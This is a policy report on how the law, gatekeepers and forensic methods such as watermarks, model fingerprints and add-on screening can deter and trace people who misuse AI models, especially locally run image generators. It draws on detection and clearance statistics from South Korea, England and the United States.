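The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, would set maximum penalties for AI-assisted fraud, money laundering and impersonation of federal officials. It cites calls in which impostors used AI to imitate the voice of the Secretary of State.

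| Offence committed with AI | Maximum prison term now | Maximum under the bill | Maximum fine under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years | 20 years | $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years | 30 years | $2 million |
| Money laundering | 20 years | 20 years | Usually $1 million or three times the sum involved, whichever is greater |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years | 3 years | $1 million |

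The bill would raise fines but would not lengthen any of these prison terms. Higher fines mean little to a fraudster who has hidden or spent the money, though they might affect a company or a wealthy professional more. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used AI, which is harder when no provider has a record of it. Lieu introduced an earlier version in 2024, and by August 2026 the new one had not moved past introduction, according to Steptoe.

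### Gatekeepers

If the state can't easily find the offender, it can put pressure on somebody the offender depends on. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed this idea in a 1986 article on gatekeeper liability, which he defined as liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts, which makes it harder for a fraudulent company to sell its shares.

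Kraakman thought it made sense to hold gatekeepers liable when four conditions were met: the penalties a state could realistically impose would not deter offenders, gatekeepers had too little reason of their own to refuse offenders, offenders could not easily find a more cooperative gatekeeper, and gatekeepers could detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Misuse of AI often meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the other two depends on the service.

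Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that nudify websites, which sell fake nudes, receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. These businesses depend on many other companies. In 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 such sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them and that 54 used Google's sign-in system. Advertisers, card companies and app stores could also refuse to deal with them.

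Governments and companies have begun to use these points of control. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that had received 200 million visits in six months, and within a year ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California. In 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI, which had repeatedly evaded Meta's ad checks. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found dozens of nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores in January 2026, and both companies then removed some.

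App stores have trouble deciding which apps to ban, because the standard editing function that removes an object from a picture and fills in the background can also undress someone. Testing every app may produce illegal images. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces on nude images, and 70 per cent did so. For many of the services that could be used for abuse, this would not have been obvious from their descriptions.

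Payment firms can influence sites that host models. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Within two months, the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another host. Kraakman warned about this weakness. A ban by one host still hinders casual users, and the PayPal closures showed that many customers of booters did not look for another way to pay.

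The law affects how hard platforms and hosts look for illegal material. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, so the duty begins only after a victim has found the image and complained. In England, a host that stores a generator for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out, which gives hosts little reason to examine the files they store. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms more reason to look, because it requires them to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10 per cent of global turnover, according to DLA Piper.

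Models are harder to remove than pictures. Platforms recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. If a woman believes a model on a hosting site can make nudes of her, the obvious way to check is to generate some, which would repeat the harm. Mai and colleagues think researchers may be able to compare her photograph directly with the model's weights, but no established method exists.

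### Liability for publishing weights

Developers of open models control access only when they decide whether to publish, but some politicians want to hold developers responsible for what users do later. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) reports a proposal to punish companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. A House Democrat has put forward a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal is limited to open models, but developers of those models would have the most difficulty using user monitoring as a defense.

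Shavell's reasoning supports making developers liable. Users who commit crimes are rarely caught and often can't pay for the harm, while developers are few, have money, and can test a model before releasing it. A developer who expected to pay for harm would have a reason to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did, or to delay release until defenders were ready.

The main economic argument against developer liability is that a developer that gives a model away receives only a small part of its benefits. If that developer had to pay for all the harm the model caused, it might not publish even a model that did far more good than harm. Liability would also do little for victims if offenders could use another model of similar ability.

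MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, defends a different form of control, in which the government would review open models before release and ban those that fail. He answers the objection that offenders would download banned models anyway by arguing, as other supporters of restriction do, that American law can reach model hosts and cloud firms. He adds that laws against child abuse images also fail to deter some offenders, yet nobody thinks they should be repealed for that reason.

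MacCarthy's ban would do little about small models already on home computers. He also argues that users can remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them, so open models deserve no special exemption. Fine-tuning can do this, but a closed model's provider can still see the customer and cut off access. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign developers and hosts, and he proposes cooperation with China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models.

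Mai and colleagues cite a narrower proposal, under which liability for a fine-tuned model would depend on whether the fine-tuning gave it a harmful capability that the original lacked. Someone who fine-tuned a general image model to generate child abuse images would be liable, but the original model's publisher usually would not. The rule would be harder to apply to a person who combined a general editing model with an add-on that only reproduced a woman's face, since neither part would be a nude generator on its own.

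Prosecutors could avoid the question of purpose if the law treated a model's weights as images. In both countries, some data that a computer can convert into an image already counts as an image, so offenders can't evade the law by storing pictures in a zip file. But a zip file contains the exact picture, whereas a model learns general patterns from its training data. Researchers in one study cited by Mai and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and found only 109 near copies. A small add-on file trained on a few photographs of one person is more likely to have memorised them, so the argument might work against that file even if it fails against the general model.

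## How misuse of a locally run model is traced to a person

Suppose a student learns that a fake nude picture of her is going round a group chat. Whoever made it has committed an offence in England, but the police still have to find that person. They could try to establish whether AI made the picture, which model made it, and who ran the model. Researchers have worked mostly on the first two questions, because the evidence is in image files and model weights, but the police need to answer the third to make an arrest. If 100,000 people have downloaded a public model, identifying it leaves 100,000 possible suspects.

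### From the picture to a suspect

Police would probably start with the account that posted the picture. The platform may hold the user's email address, phone number and login IP address, which the internet provider may be able to match to a household. The student may know something more useful, such as that the fake is based on a photograph she sent to six friends. The suspects would then be those friends and anyone they passed it to. Once police have a suspect, they can seize phones and computers, ask for access to online accounts and interview the person under caution. The law firm Slater Heelis tells people under investigation to expect these steps.

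Nobody needs to identify the model for any of this. The table shows which evidence depends on a company running the model.

| Evidence | Model run by a company | Model on the offender's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | In the company's logs | On the offender's disk, if they kept them |
| User's account and payment details | Held by the company | None |
| Reports to the authorities | The company may notice and report | None |
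| Label on the output | The company can add one every time | The user can leave it out or remove it |
| Account that sent or published the result | Held by the platform | Held by the platform |
| Payments from victims | Bank and cryptocurrency records | Bank and cryptocurrency records |
| Who had the original photographs | The victim may know | The victim may know |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers who publish a model's weights can't monitor its use, trace misuse to its source or enforce labels on its output. Some of the group work for Z.AI, which makes the open GLM models, so this admission comes partly from a developer.

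When an offender runs a model locally, the prompts, discarded drafts and add-on files trained on the victim's photographs may all be on one disk. Police need a suspect before they can seize the disk, but once they have it, they don't have to ask a foreign company for the evidence.

How often victims can name the offender depends on who the victims are. Cui, Wu and Zhang (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026) collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. They classified 55.8 per cent as showing people who were not celebrities, against 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. Part of that rise comes from the choice of site, since a main subject of the earlier research was MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets. Targets who aren't celebrities may also be strangers to the offender, though Cui and colleagues think many come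 from users' own social circles.

On that board, one person typically posts a photograph and asks for a fake, and somebody else makes it. A small group makes many of the fakes, and the busiest maker produced 780 items. The victim may be able to guess who had her photograph, but that leads to the person who asked for the fake, and the maker may be a stranger in another country.

### Detectors and watermarks

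A detector estimates the probability that AI made a single image. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector, Hive, which flagged 13,539 of the sexual images they had collected. They then trained a second detector to find genuine photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, and it flagged 2,363 more that Hive had classed as real. With Hive alone, about 15 per cent of the fakes they counted would have passed as photographs. That share is rough because the second detector was trained on only 206 pictures.

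Whether a picture is real or synthetic matters a great deal when it shows a child, because a real photograph means there is a child for the police to find. It may not matter for a picture of an adult in England, where the law covers both.

A watermark, a hidden pattern that can link an image to a model, is most reliable when a company hosts the model and adds the mark on its own servers, where users can't interfere. With an open model, marking happens on the user's machine, and if a separate program does it, the user can leave that program out. A developer can instead train the model itself to produce the mark, but fine-tuning may remove it, and Mai and colleagues describe the research on this as mixed. A mark is therefore useful evidence when it is present, but its absence is not evidence either way.

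A developer could in theory give each person who downloads a model a copy with a slightly different mark, so that an image could be traced to a particular download. But people pass copies on, and a downloader can give false contact details.

### Fingerprints of image models

Models also leave unintended traces. Each image generator produces slight regularities, and averaging several of its images cancels out the subject matter and leaves a pattern that researchers call a fingerprint. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, built a method that compares the fingerprint of a set of images from one source with those of known models, and either identifies the nearest one or reports that the source is unfamiliar. The method doesn't need the suspect model itself.

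Given eight images from an unfamiliar model and eight from a familiar one, the method would rate the unfamiliar set as the stranger of the two 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best rival method and 50 per cent for guessing. The test covered 29 unfamiliar models and 12 familiar ones, and the results are averaged over ten kinds of processing, such as compression and blurring.

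Fine-tuning can defeat the method of tracing sets of images to the model that made them. The method traced 551 of 576 sets to the original model when that model had been only lightly altered or merged with another, but only 1 of 360 when it had been heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style. Replacing the component that turns the model's internal representation into pixels caused the method to identify the wrong version of Stable Diffusion in all 24 sets tested. People who make images on 4chan rely on thousands of shared fine-tuned models. If those models resemble the ones heavily tuned for style, the method would fail on much of the material that police care about.

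Correctly identifying the model narrows the search very little. Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5 per cent of the 4chan videos to one family of open models, Wan, so learning that a video came from Wan would rule out only about a third of the material. *CSF* (2026), another fingerprinting method, aims to identify only the family, because its main use is in licence disputes, where a developer wants to know whether a rival's product derives from a restricted model. Fingerprints might help police more by linking cases. If two sets of images share the pattern of the same unusual model, one person may have made both, and a mistake they made in either case could reveal who they are.

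### Tests of the training data

When police find a model on a disk and suspect it generates abuse images, they may want to know whether somebody trained it on such images. A membership test checks whether the model handles one candidate image better than it would if it had not been trained on that image. One way is to add random noise to the image, have the model restore it, and measure the error.

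Some tests check whether a model was trained on a particular image. Mai and colleagues judge that a court would need these tests to raise almost no false alarms, and that existing ones don't reliably meet that standard. They work better on small add-on files trained on a few pictures, which add-ons made for sexual images often are. The tester also has to know which image to try. A newer method, identity inference, tests whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person. That is closer to what a victim needs, but nobody can yet show reliably that the training combined her identity with nude images.

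This may be the technical aid most likely to point to a person. If an add-on was found to have been trained on photographs that the victim had shared with only three people, the suspects would narrow to those three and anyone who had copied their files. The methods are not yet dependable enough to narrow suspects this way.

### Metadata and the screening of add-on files

Software often writes a record of its work into the files it saves. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 add-on files for image models on a large hosting site. About 21 per cent carried a detailed training record, with information about the pictures and the words that trigger the add-on. Another 45 per cent carried little more than the name of the base model, a count of training steps and one trigger word. Anyone can edit or delete these records, so they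 are most useful for tracing people who didn't think to do so. Only 22 of 13,224 detailed records showed the full pattern that researchers associate with a deliberately hidden function, but somebody hiding a function would probably not leave a detailed record.

Generating abuse images to test an add-on could be a crime, so Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) test add-ons without generating any in *Evaluation without Generation*. They feed random noise through the model with the add-on attached, record the activity inside the model, and stop before it produces a picture. A classifier then compares that activity with the activity from add-ons of known purpose. Through authorised organisations, the researchers had access to 18, 34 and 74 add-ons specialised for child abuse images, for three different base models, and the method caught all of them.

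These samples are small, and a method that missed one file in ten would still catch all 18 about 15 per cent of the time. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that the results don't show near-perfect detection in practice. False alarms may be the larger problem for a hosting site. The method wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of harmless add-ons for two of the base models and 4.2 per cent for the third. Civitai alone reports hundreds of thousands of new add-ons in a single month. At 4.2 per cent, every 100,000 harmless files would produce 4,200 false alarms, and staff couldn't lawfully check them by running the files.

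Africa and colleagues use a simpler method that doesn't run the model. It finds the direction in which the add-on's weights change the model most strongly, which reflects the subject of the training pictures. It scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect, at telling apart add-ons trained on faces of children, young people or adults. Changing the scale or precision of the weights didn't defeat it. The researchers couldn't use abuse material, so they tested the method only on lawful substitutes, which may be easier to tell apart.

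Both methods reveal what a file is for but not who made it. They would lead to a person mainly when the file is on a hosting site, which has a record of the account that uploaded it, or on a seized disk, whose owner the police already know.

### Proving what a tool was for

Finding the person may not be enough for a conviction. The new offences of making or supplying a generator depend on its purpose, and many general image models can produce nudes though they weren't built to. As of November 2026, Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution in England or the United States that could serve as a guide. They expect early cases to rest on ordinary evidence, such as where the file circulated, how it was advertised, and the prompts and file names on the disk.

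Where that evidence is missing, prosecutors might measure the model's propensity, meaning how readily it produces sexual images compared with other images, or its uplift, meaning how much easier it makes the offence than existing tools do. Neither has an established test for image generators, and both measure the model file, while the charge concerns a person's purpose. England's reasonable-person test for adult image generators reduces that gap.

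If a suspect combined several tools that are each harmless alone, prosecutors would have a better basis for a charge in the images than in the tools. But for images of adults, they would have to show that the image depicts an identifiable person, and Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how closely a synthetic face must resemble a real person.

Purpose is easier to prove for other kinds of misuse. A fraudster's messages and bank transfers show what they used the model for, and breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder used.

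### The Grok investigations

British police have already had to investigate a wave of sexual images that X users made with Grok around the turn of 2026. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of about 50,000 of Grok's image conversations on X, found that roughly 3 per cent produced a non-consensual intimate image. Private individuals made up 22.7 per cent of the targets, well below the share of non-celebrities among targets on 4chan.

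Grok is a company-run model, not a local one. Users made requests through accounts, and many of those requests were public posts, so its misuse should be among the easiest AI misuse for investigators to trace.

Police have mostly not traced misuse to a person, at least in the cases that reached the press. *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (Felicity, 2026) reports that police failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases. Officers had trouble tracing anonymous users, getting information from X and pursuing suspects abroad. Jess Davies, one of the victims, has campaigned on the subject for five years. Writing for the Good Law Project, she asked whether the men would have acted "with such impunity" if creating the images had already been illegal. The offence of creating such images came into force too late for the first wave, but it would not have helped police identify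 the men.

Journalists look for cases that have gone wrong, so the cases they report can't show how often the police fail. Police records are little help, because forces had no category for the problem. Greater Manchester Police (2026) searched for deepfake image offences since June 2025 and found two. Another search by Greater Manchester Police (2026), covering sexual offences from 1 December to 13 January, found none that mentioned Grok or X. Both searches relied on keywords such as "AI" in officers' notes, and would have missed a report that an officer filed as harassment. Cleveland Police had no similar figures and warned against comparing forces, because they record such information differently.

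Another case shows that a provider's records can lead to a suspect. In July 2026 Grok's developer, xAI, sued a user whom prosecutors had already charged over child abuse images, alleging that he had created fake accounts to get around its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026), reports had helped trigger the criminal investigation. American law requires platforms that learn of child abuse images to report them to a national clearinghouse. For adult images, platforms only have to remove the picture on request, so the police have to ask for the user's details. That difference probably explains part of the contrast.

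If the offenders had used a local model, there would have been no Grok logs in any of these cases. This might have changed little for the women whose cases stalled, since the police weren't getting the information anyway. The remaining trail would have been the X account that posted the picture, and the officers were already having trouble with X. The broadcaster Narinder Kaur has met a similar obstacle. Tech Times UK's *I Felt Utterly Degraded* (2026) reports that more than 20 pornographic fakes of her circulated on X despite repeated complaints to the police. Investigators lose much more when offenders use local models to make images of children, because companies must report those images.

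Regulators have pursued the companies instead. Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, and the data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), opened formal investigations into X and xAI in February. Those cases may improve the companies' safeguards and their cooperation with police. If someone had made the images with a model on their own computer, regulators could still have put pressure on X as the publisher, but there would have been no company running the model to put pressure on.

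### Fraud and intrusion

A fraudster who clones a voice on a home computer still has to receive the victim's money. Investigators start with the victim's bank, which has a record of the receiving account, and follow the transfers. The first person they identify is often a money mule, someone who lends or sells the use of a bank account, and the money may leave the country within hours.

Cryptocurrency can move quickly, but Bitcoin keeps a permanent public record of every transfer, which investigators can examine years later. Thieves took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. In 2022 American agents arrested a couple in New York after following some of the coins to accounts in their names and finding the keys to most of the rest in one suspect's online storage. The trail would have been the same if the thieves had used AI.

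Intruders may never receive a payment, so investigators try to identify them by looking for malicious code, rented servers, email accounts and hours of activity that recur across attacks. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry ransomware. The attackers had reused code, servers and email accounts, and some of those accounts were linked to others that Park used under his own name. North Korea has not handed him over.

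AI could weaken some of the evidence analysts use to identify attackers, such as programming habits, mistakes in a second language and working hours. A model that works at any hour, writes fluent English and produces new code for each target leaves fewer of these clues. But it doesn't hide a reused server, a cryptocurrency wallet or rental payments for machines that can run the largest models.

### Biological attack

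Someone planning mass harm might reveal the plan early through their questions to a hosted model, but a local model removes that chance. After a biological attack, investigators can use microbial forensics to compare the pathogen's genetic material with samples from laboratories. This can help identify the source because separate stocks of the same organism gradually pick up different mutations.

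The best-known case is the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The Federal Bureau of Investigation found four distinctive mutations in the spores and collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories. Eight contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to a single flask at an army research institute. This took years, and many people had access to the flask, so investigators settled on one scientist, Bruce Ivins, largely through other evidence, such as records of his late nights in the laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

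If somebody engineered the organism, its DNA may also show whose methods they used, because laboratories tend to reuse the same sequences and ways of joining them. In the 2020 Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, a public competition, teams trained models to match engineered DNA to the laboratory that designed it, choosing from more than 1,000 candidates. The winning entry included the right laboratory in its top ten about 95 per cent of the time.

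That would be a good start if the attacker worked at one of those laboratories. A newcomer who had learned from a local model would not be in the database, and if they copied a published design, the method would probably lead police to the scientists who published it. Records from suppliers who had sold DNA, cultures or equipment to the attacker would be more useful, if the suppliers had checked who was buying.

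## How often offenders are caught now

The estimated detection rate is the share of offences that victims report multiplied by the share of reports that lead police to a suspect or a charge. Few police forces record whether an offender used AI, let alone whether the model ran locally, so the table covers all offences of each kind, with or without AI.

| Offence | Share reported | Share of reports that succeed | Estimated detection rate |
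|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, South Korea, after October 2024 | Unknown, assumed 10–50% | 80% (police find a suspect) | 8–40% |
| Intimate image abuse, England and Wales, 2019–2022 | Unknown, assumed 10–50% | 4% (charge or summons) | 0.4–2% |
| Fraud, England and Wales, 2021–22 | 14% | 0.8% (charge or summons) | 0.1% |
| Online crime of all kinds, United States, 2018 estimate | About 17% | 0.3% (enforcement action) | 0.05% |

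The range for sexual images is wide because there is no good measure of how many victims go to the police. The Korean row counts cases in which police found a suspect, while the English row counts only cases that led to a charge.

All four are rates per offence, so a fraudster with 500 victims runs a higher risk than the table suggests.

### South Korea's clearance rates

South Korea publishes unusually detailed figures on sexual deepfakes. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat rooms where members shared fake sexual images of people they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, and an amended law took effect on 16 October. It made creating a fake a crime even if the maker never meant to distribute it, raised maximum sentences, and made it an offence to possess or watch one, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's policy institute in Gyeonggi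 Province. Police could already work undercover in cases with child victims, and later amendments extended this to cases with adult victims.

Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, reports that police cleared 80 per cent of the deepfake offences recorded after the law changed (1,462 of 1,827). They arrested 1,438 people and held 72 in custody. The figures for all online sex crime, which also includes secret filming and child abuse images, are similar. The 2024–25 row comes from The Korea Herald and the 2025–26 row from 김 (2026), in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

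| Crackdown | Recorded offences | Cleared | Clearance rate | People arrested | Held in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4,413 | 3,411 | 77% | 3,557 | 221 |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 4,411 | 3,267 | 74% | 3,430 | 148 |

Police had cleared only 2,273 such cases in the year before the first of these crackdowns, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025).

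These clearance rates are very high for online crime, especially as foreign platforms often don't help. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign platforms and messaging services and received answers to 58 per cent.

Many of the offenders were probably easy to find without that data. Teenagers made up 59.5 per cent of deepfake suspects in the latest crackdown (성, 2026, *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박*). A Seoul police officer told The Korea Times that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment to share among friends. A victim whose classmates are passing a picture around can often guess who made it.

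Police also started many cases by looking for offenders. 김 reports that they ran 879 undercover investigations in the latest crackdown, about 243 per cent more than the year before. These led to 877 arrests, a quarter of the total. In another case, a man in his twenties had advertised on social media since 2023 that he would turn photographs of customers' acquaintances into sexual videos. Police arrested him and 112 men who had bought from him. Cases like this add offences to the statistics that victims may never have noticed. They also raise the clearance rate, because police have already identified the offender when they record the offence.

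The seller was in business for about three years before police stopped him, and they presumably found his customers through his records. Someone who makes the same video with a local model has no seller who can expose them, so the 80 per cent rate is a poor guide to the risk they run, even if half of all victims went to the police.

### Whether the Korean law deterred anyone

Korean police received 17.57 reports a day from victims in the week of 7 to 13 September 2024 and 2.86 a day between 18 and 25 October, according to The Korea Times (2024). The later period began two days after the new law took effect, so the fall could look like a response to it.

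Other police totals show that most of the fall came earlier. Victims had filed 812 reports by 25 September, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024), and 964 by 25 October. Of the 152 reports filed in between, about 20 came in the final week and the other 130 or so over about three weeks, at six a day. Reports had therefore already dropped by two-thirds before the law could have had much effect, although publicity about the coming change may have discouraged some people.

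The September peak in reports probably reflects a change in victims' behavior more than in offenders'. News of the Telegram rooms would have led people to look for pictures of themselves and report images made months before. Once they had done so, the daily number of reports fell, but in late October it was still above the pre-crackdown average of 1.85, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*.

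Recorded offences then went up. Police counted 1,603 deepfake offences between January and October 2025, compared with 964 reports over nearly the same months of 2024. South Korea's national support centre for victims, which keeps separate records, handled 16.8 per cent more cases of synthetic or edited images in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*. The rise doesn't prove that the law failed, because the law had turned buyers and viewers into offenders, police were looking harder, and victims may have become more willing to come forward.

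Between January and October 2026, police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences, 26.6 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Police credit tougher punishment and the government's wider response. Undercover work was expanding at the time, which would normally raise the count, so this fall is stronger evidence for deterrence than the one in autumn 2024.

The police total for the whole crackdown, from November 2025, is 1,168, which is lower than the total for the shorter period of ten months from January. The same thing happened a year earlier, when the total was 1,553 for the longer period and 1,603 for the shorter one. The two series must count different things, but both fell by about a quarter.

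There are several other possible explanations for the fall. Other categories of online sex crime grew by almost exactly as much as deepfake offences fell, so some offenders may have switched to other offences. Police may also have begun to record more fakes of minors as child abuse images, which were the largest category in the latest crackdown. Some people may have stopped buying fakes and started making them at home, where police are less likely to notice. The support centre's figures for 2026 could help to settle this, but they are not out yet.

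A comparison with Japan gives the deterrence explanation some support. Japanese police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). If better image tools were driving offending up in both countries, something in South Korea was holding it down. But a comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and Japan's rise may partly come from closer police attention.

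Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects has fallen from about 81 per cent in 2024 to about 60 per cent. Warnings in schools may have deterred them. It is at least as likely that police shifted their attention from teenagers to the adults who sell and buy fakes, since the new offences of buying and viewing cover many of those adults.

Even if the 2026 fall is real, we can't tell what caused it, because South Korea lengthened sentences, created new offences, expanded undercover work and taught pupils about deepfakes within about two years. Research on offline crime suggests that the arrests mattered more than the longer sentences. 백 and 박 cite a survey in which pupils were asked what would prevent deepfake crimes in schools. Education was the most common choice, at 85.5 per cent, and 79.8 per cent chose fast and certain punishment.

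### Intimate images in England and Wales

The English figure comes from the charity Refuge, which asked police forces for their records. The 24 forces that answered had recorded 13,860 intimate image offences between January 2019 and July 2022, and about 4 per cent had led to a charge or summons. At that time prosecutors generally had to prove that the person who shared an image meant to cause distress. Parliament removed that requirement in 2024, so the rate may have risen since. Making a fake intimate image of an adult was not yet a crime, so these cases mostly involve sharing real pictures.

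Many victims seek help from someone other than the police. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for adults, recorded nearly 25,000 reports in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*. The helpline reported over 20,800 images for removal and got more than 94 per cent of them taken down. A victim who mainly wants the picture gone has good reason to call the helpline first, and may never call the police.

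Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 no prosecutions for making or supplying an image generator. This is weak evidence about how enforceable the new offences are, because the English offence for adult images had been in force for less than five months and investigations involving seized computers often take longer.

### AI-made images of children

Police have made arrests over AI-made child abuse images, but there is no count of offences, so the share of offenders caught is unknown. The largest known operation, which Europol announced in February 2025, involved 19 countries and led to 25 arrests. It began with a Danish man who ran a website where people paid to see such images. As with the Korean seller, investigators found customers through the supplier, and they identified 273 suspects among the site's users.

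Police also find offenders through reports from technology companies. Between March and October 2026, Korean police opened 165 investigations from leads supplied by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, and other foreign bodies, and arrested 70 people, according to 김. These figures cover only cases where police had a lead, so they don't show how many offenders leave none.

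Hundreds of British under-18s have told a confidential helpline that sexual images of them were fake or manipulated, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The helpline works to get images removed, so these reports don't necessarily become police cases.

### Fraud

The figures for fraud in England and Wales are much better, because the national crime survey asks a large sample of people about frauds they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. The survey estimate for the year to March 2022 was about 4.5 million frauds. About 14 per cent of victims told the police or Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, which makes about 630,000 reports. In the same year, according to the National Audit Office, 4,816 frauds ended in a charge or summons. That is 0.8 per cent of reported frauds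 and 0.1 per cent of all frauds, or one in about 930.

Better reporting alone would not change the rate much. If every victim had come forward and police had charged the same share of reports, it would still have been only 0.8 per cent. In practice it would probably have been lower, because the same number of detectives would have had seven times as many reports to handle.

The figures are a few years old, but the survey still estimated about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. Police would have needed to bring about 42,000 charges to reach a charge rate of even 1 per cent.

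The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 of them, or 2 per cent, involved AI, with losses of roughly $893 million. The true share is probably higher, because victims supply most of this information, and somebody who loses money to a well-written email has no way of knowing that a model wrote it. Other victims may blame AI for a human impostor's voice, but that mistake is probably less common.

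### Intrusion

The best-known enforcement rate for cybercrime dates from 2018, when Third Way, an American think tank, estimated that 0.3 per cent of incidents reported to the FBI led to enforcement action. Allowing for unreported incidents, it put the rate nearer 0.05 per cent, which implies that victims report about one incident in six. Most complaints to the FBI are about fraud, so these figures are a poor guide to the odds of catching a hacker, though people often quote them that way.

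The limited evidence on intrusion alone suggests that the rate is no better. Courts in England and Wales see only dozens of prosecutions a year under the Computer Misuse Act, the main law against hacking, while the crime survey has in recent years estimated roughly a million computer misuse offences annually. That would be fewer than one prosecution for every 10,000 offences. This ratio understates an individual hacker's risk of prosecution, because one person can infect thousands of computers and prosecutors may charge intruders with fraud or blackmail instead.

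In Fukuoka Prefecture, Japan, police cleared about six times as many frauds as cases of unauthorised access in 2025, relative to the number of people who sought help with each. According to Fukuoka Prefectural Police's *令和７年中のサイバー犯罪の情勢について*, unauthorised access made up 40 per cent of the cybercrime problems people brought to the police but only 6 per cent of cleared cases. Fraud and dishonest trading made up 20 per cent of the problems, and fraud made up 19 per cent of cleared cases. The ratio is rough because some of those who sought help may not have been victims of a crime.

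Japan's National Police Agency (警察庁) similarly says in the introduction to *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026) that cyberattacks carry a relatively low risk of exposure, which gives attackers the advantage.

### Attempts at mass harm

Too few biological attacks have occurred to calculate how often offenders are caught. In the known cases, investigators usually found a culprit eventually, but sometimes only by luck.

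In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers and learned the truth a year later, after Rajneesh accused some of his followers. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. It used a harmless strain and nobody fell ill, so the police didn't know there had been an attack until they arrested members over the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

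A successful attack would bring an enormous investigation, and the chance of catching the attacker would be far higher than for fraud. A failed attempt might pass unnoticed, and the attacker could try again.

### Why counts of AI crime are poor

Searching police records for keywords, as Greater Manchester Police did, doesn't produce a reliable count of crimes involving AI. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Police Service of Northern Ireland reports that a search of its call-handling system for "AI" found 48 records in 2024 and 63 in 2025. Those records would include calls that mentioned AI only in passing, and the 31 per cent rise could come entirely from call handlers using the term more often.

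Counts from the same country can differ widely even when the offence has its own law. For South Korea in 2022, 백 and 박 give two police figures, 170 deepfake offences and 160 reports, while *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025) gives 52 cases. A trend that starts from 52 looks about three times as steep as one that starts from 160.

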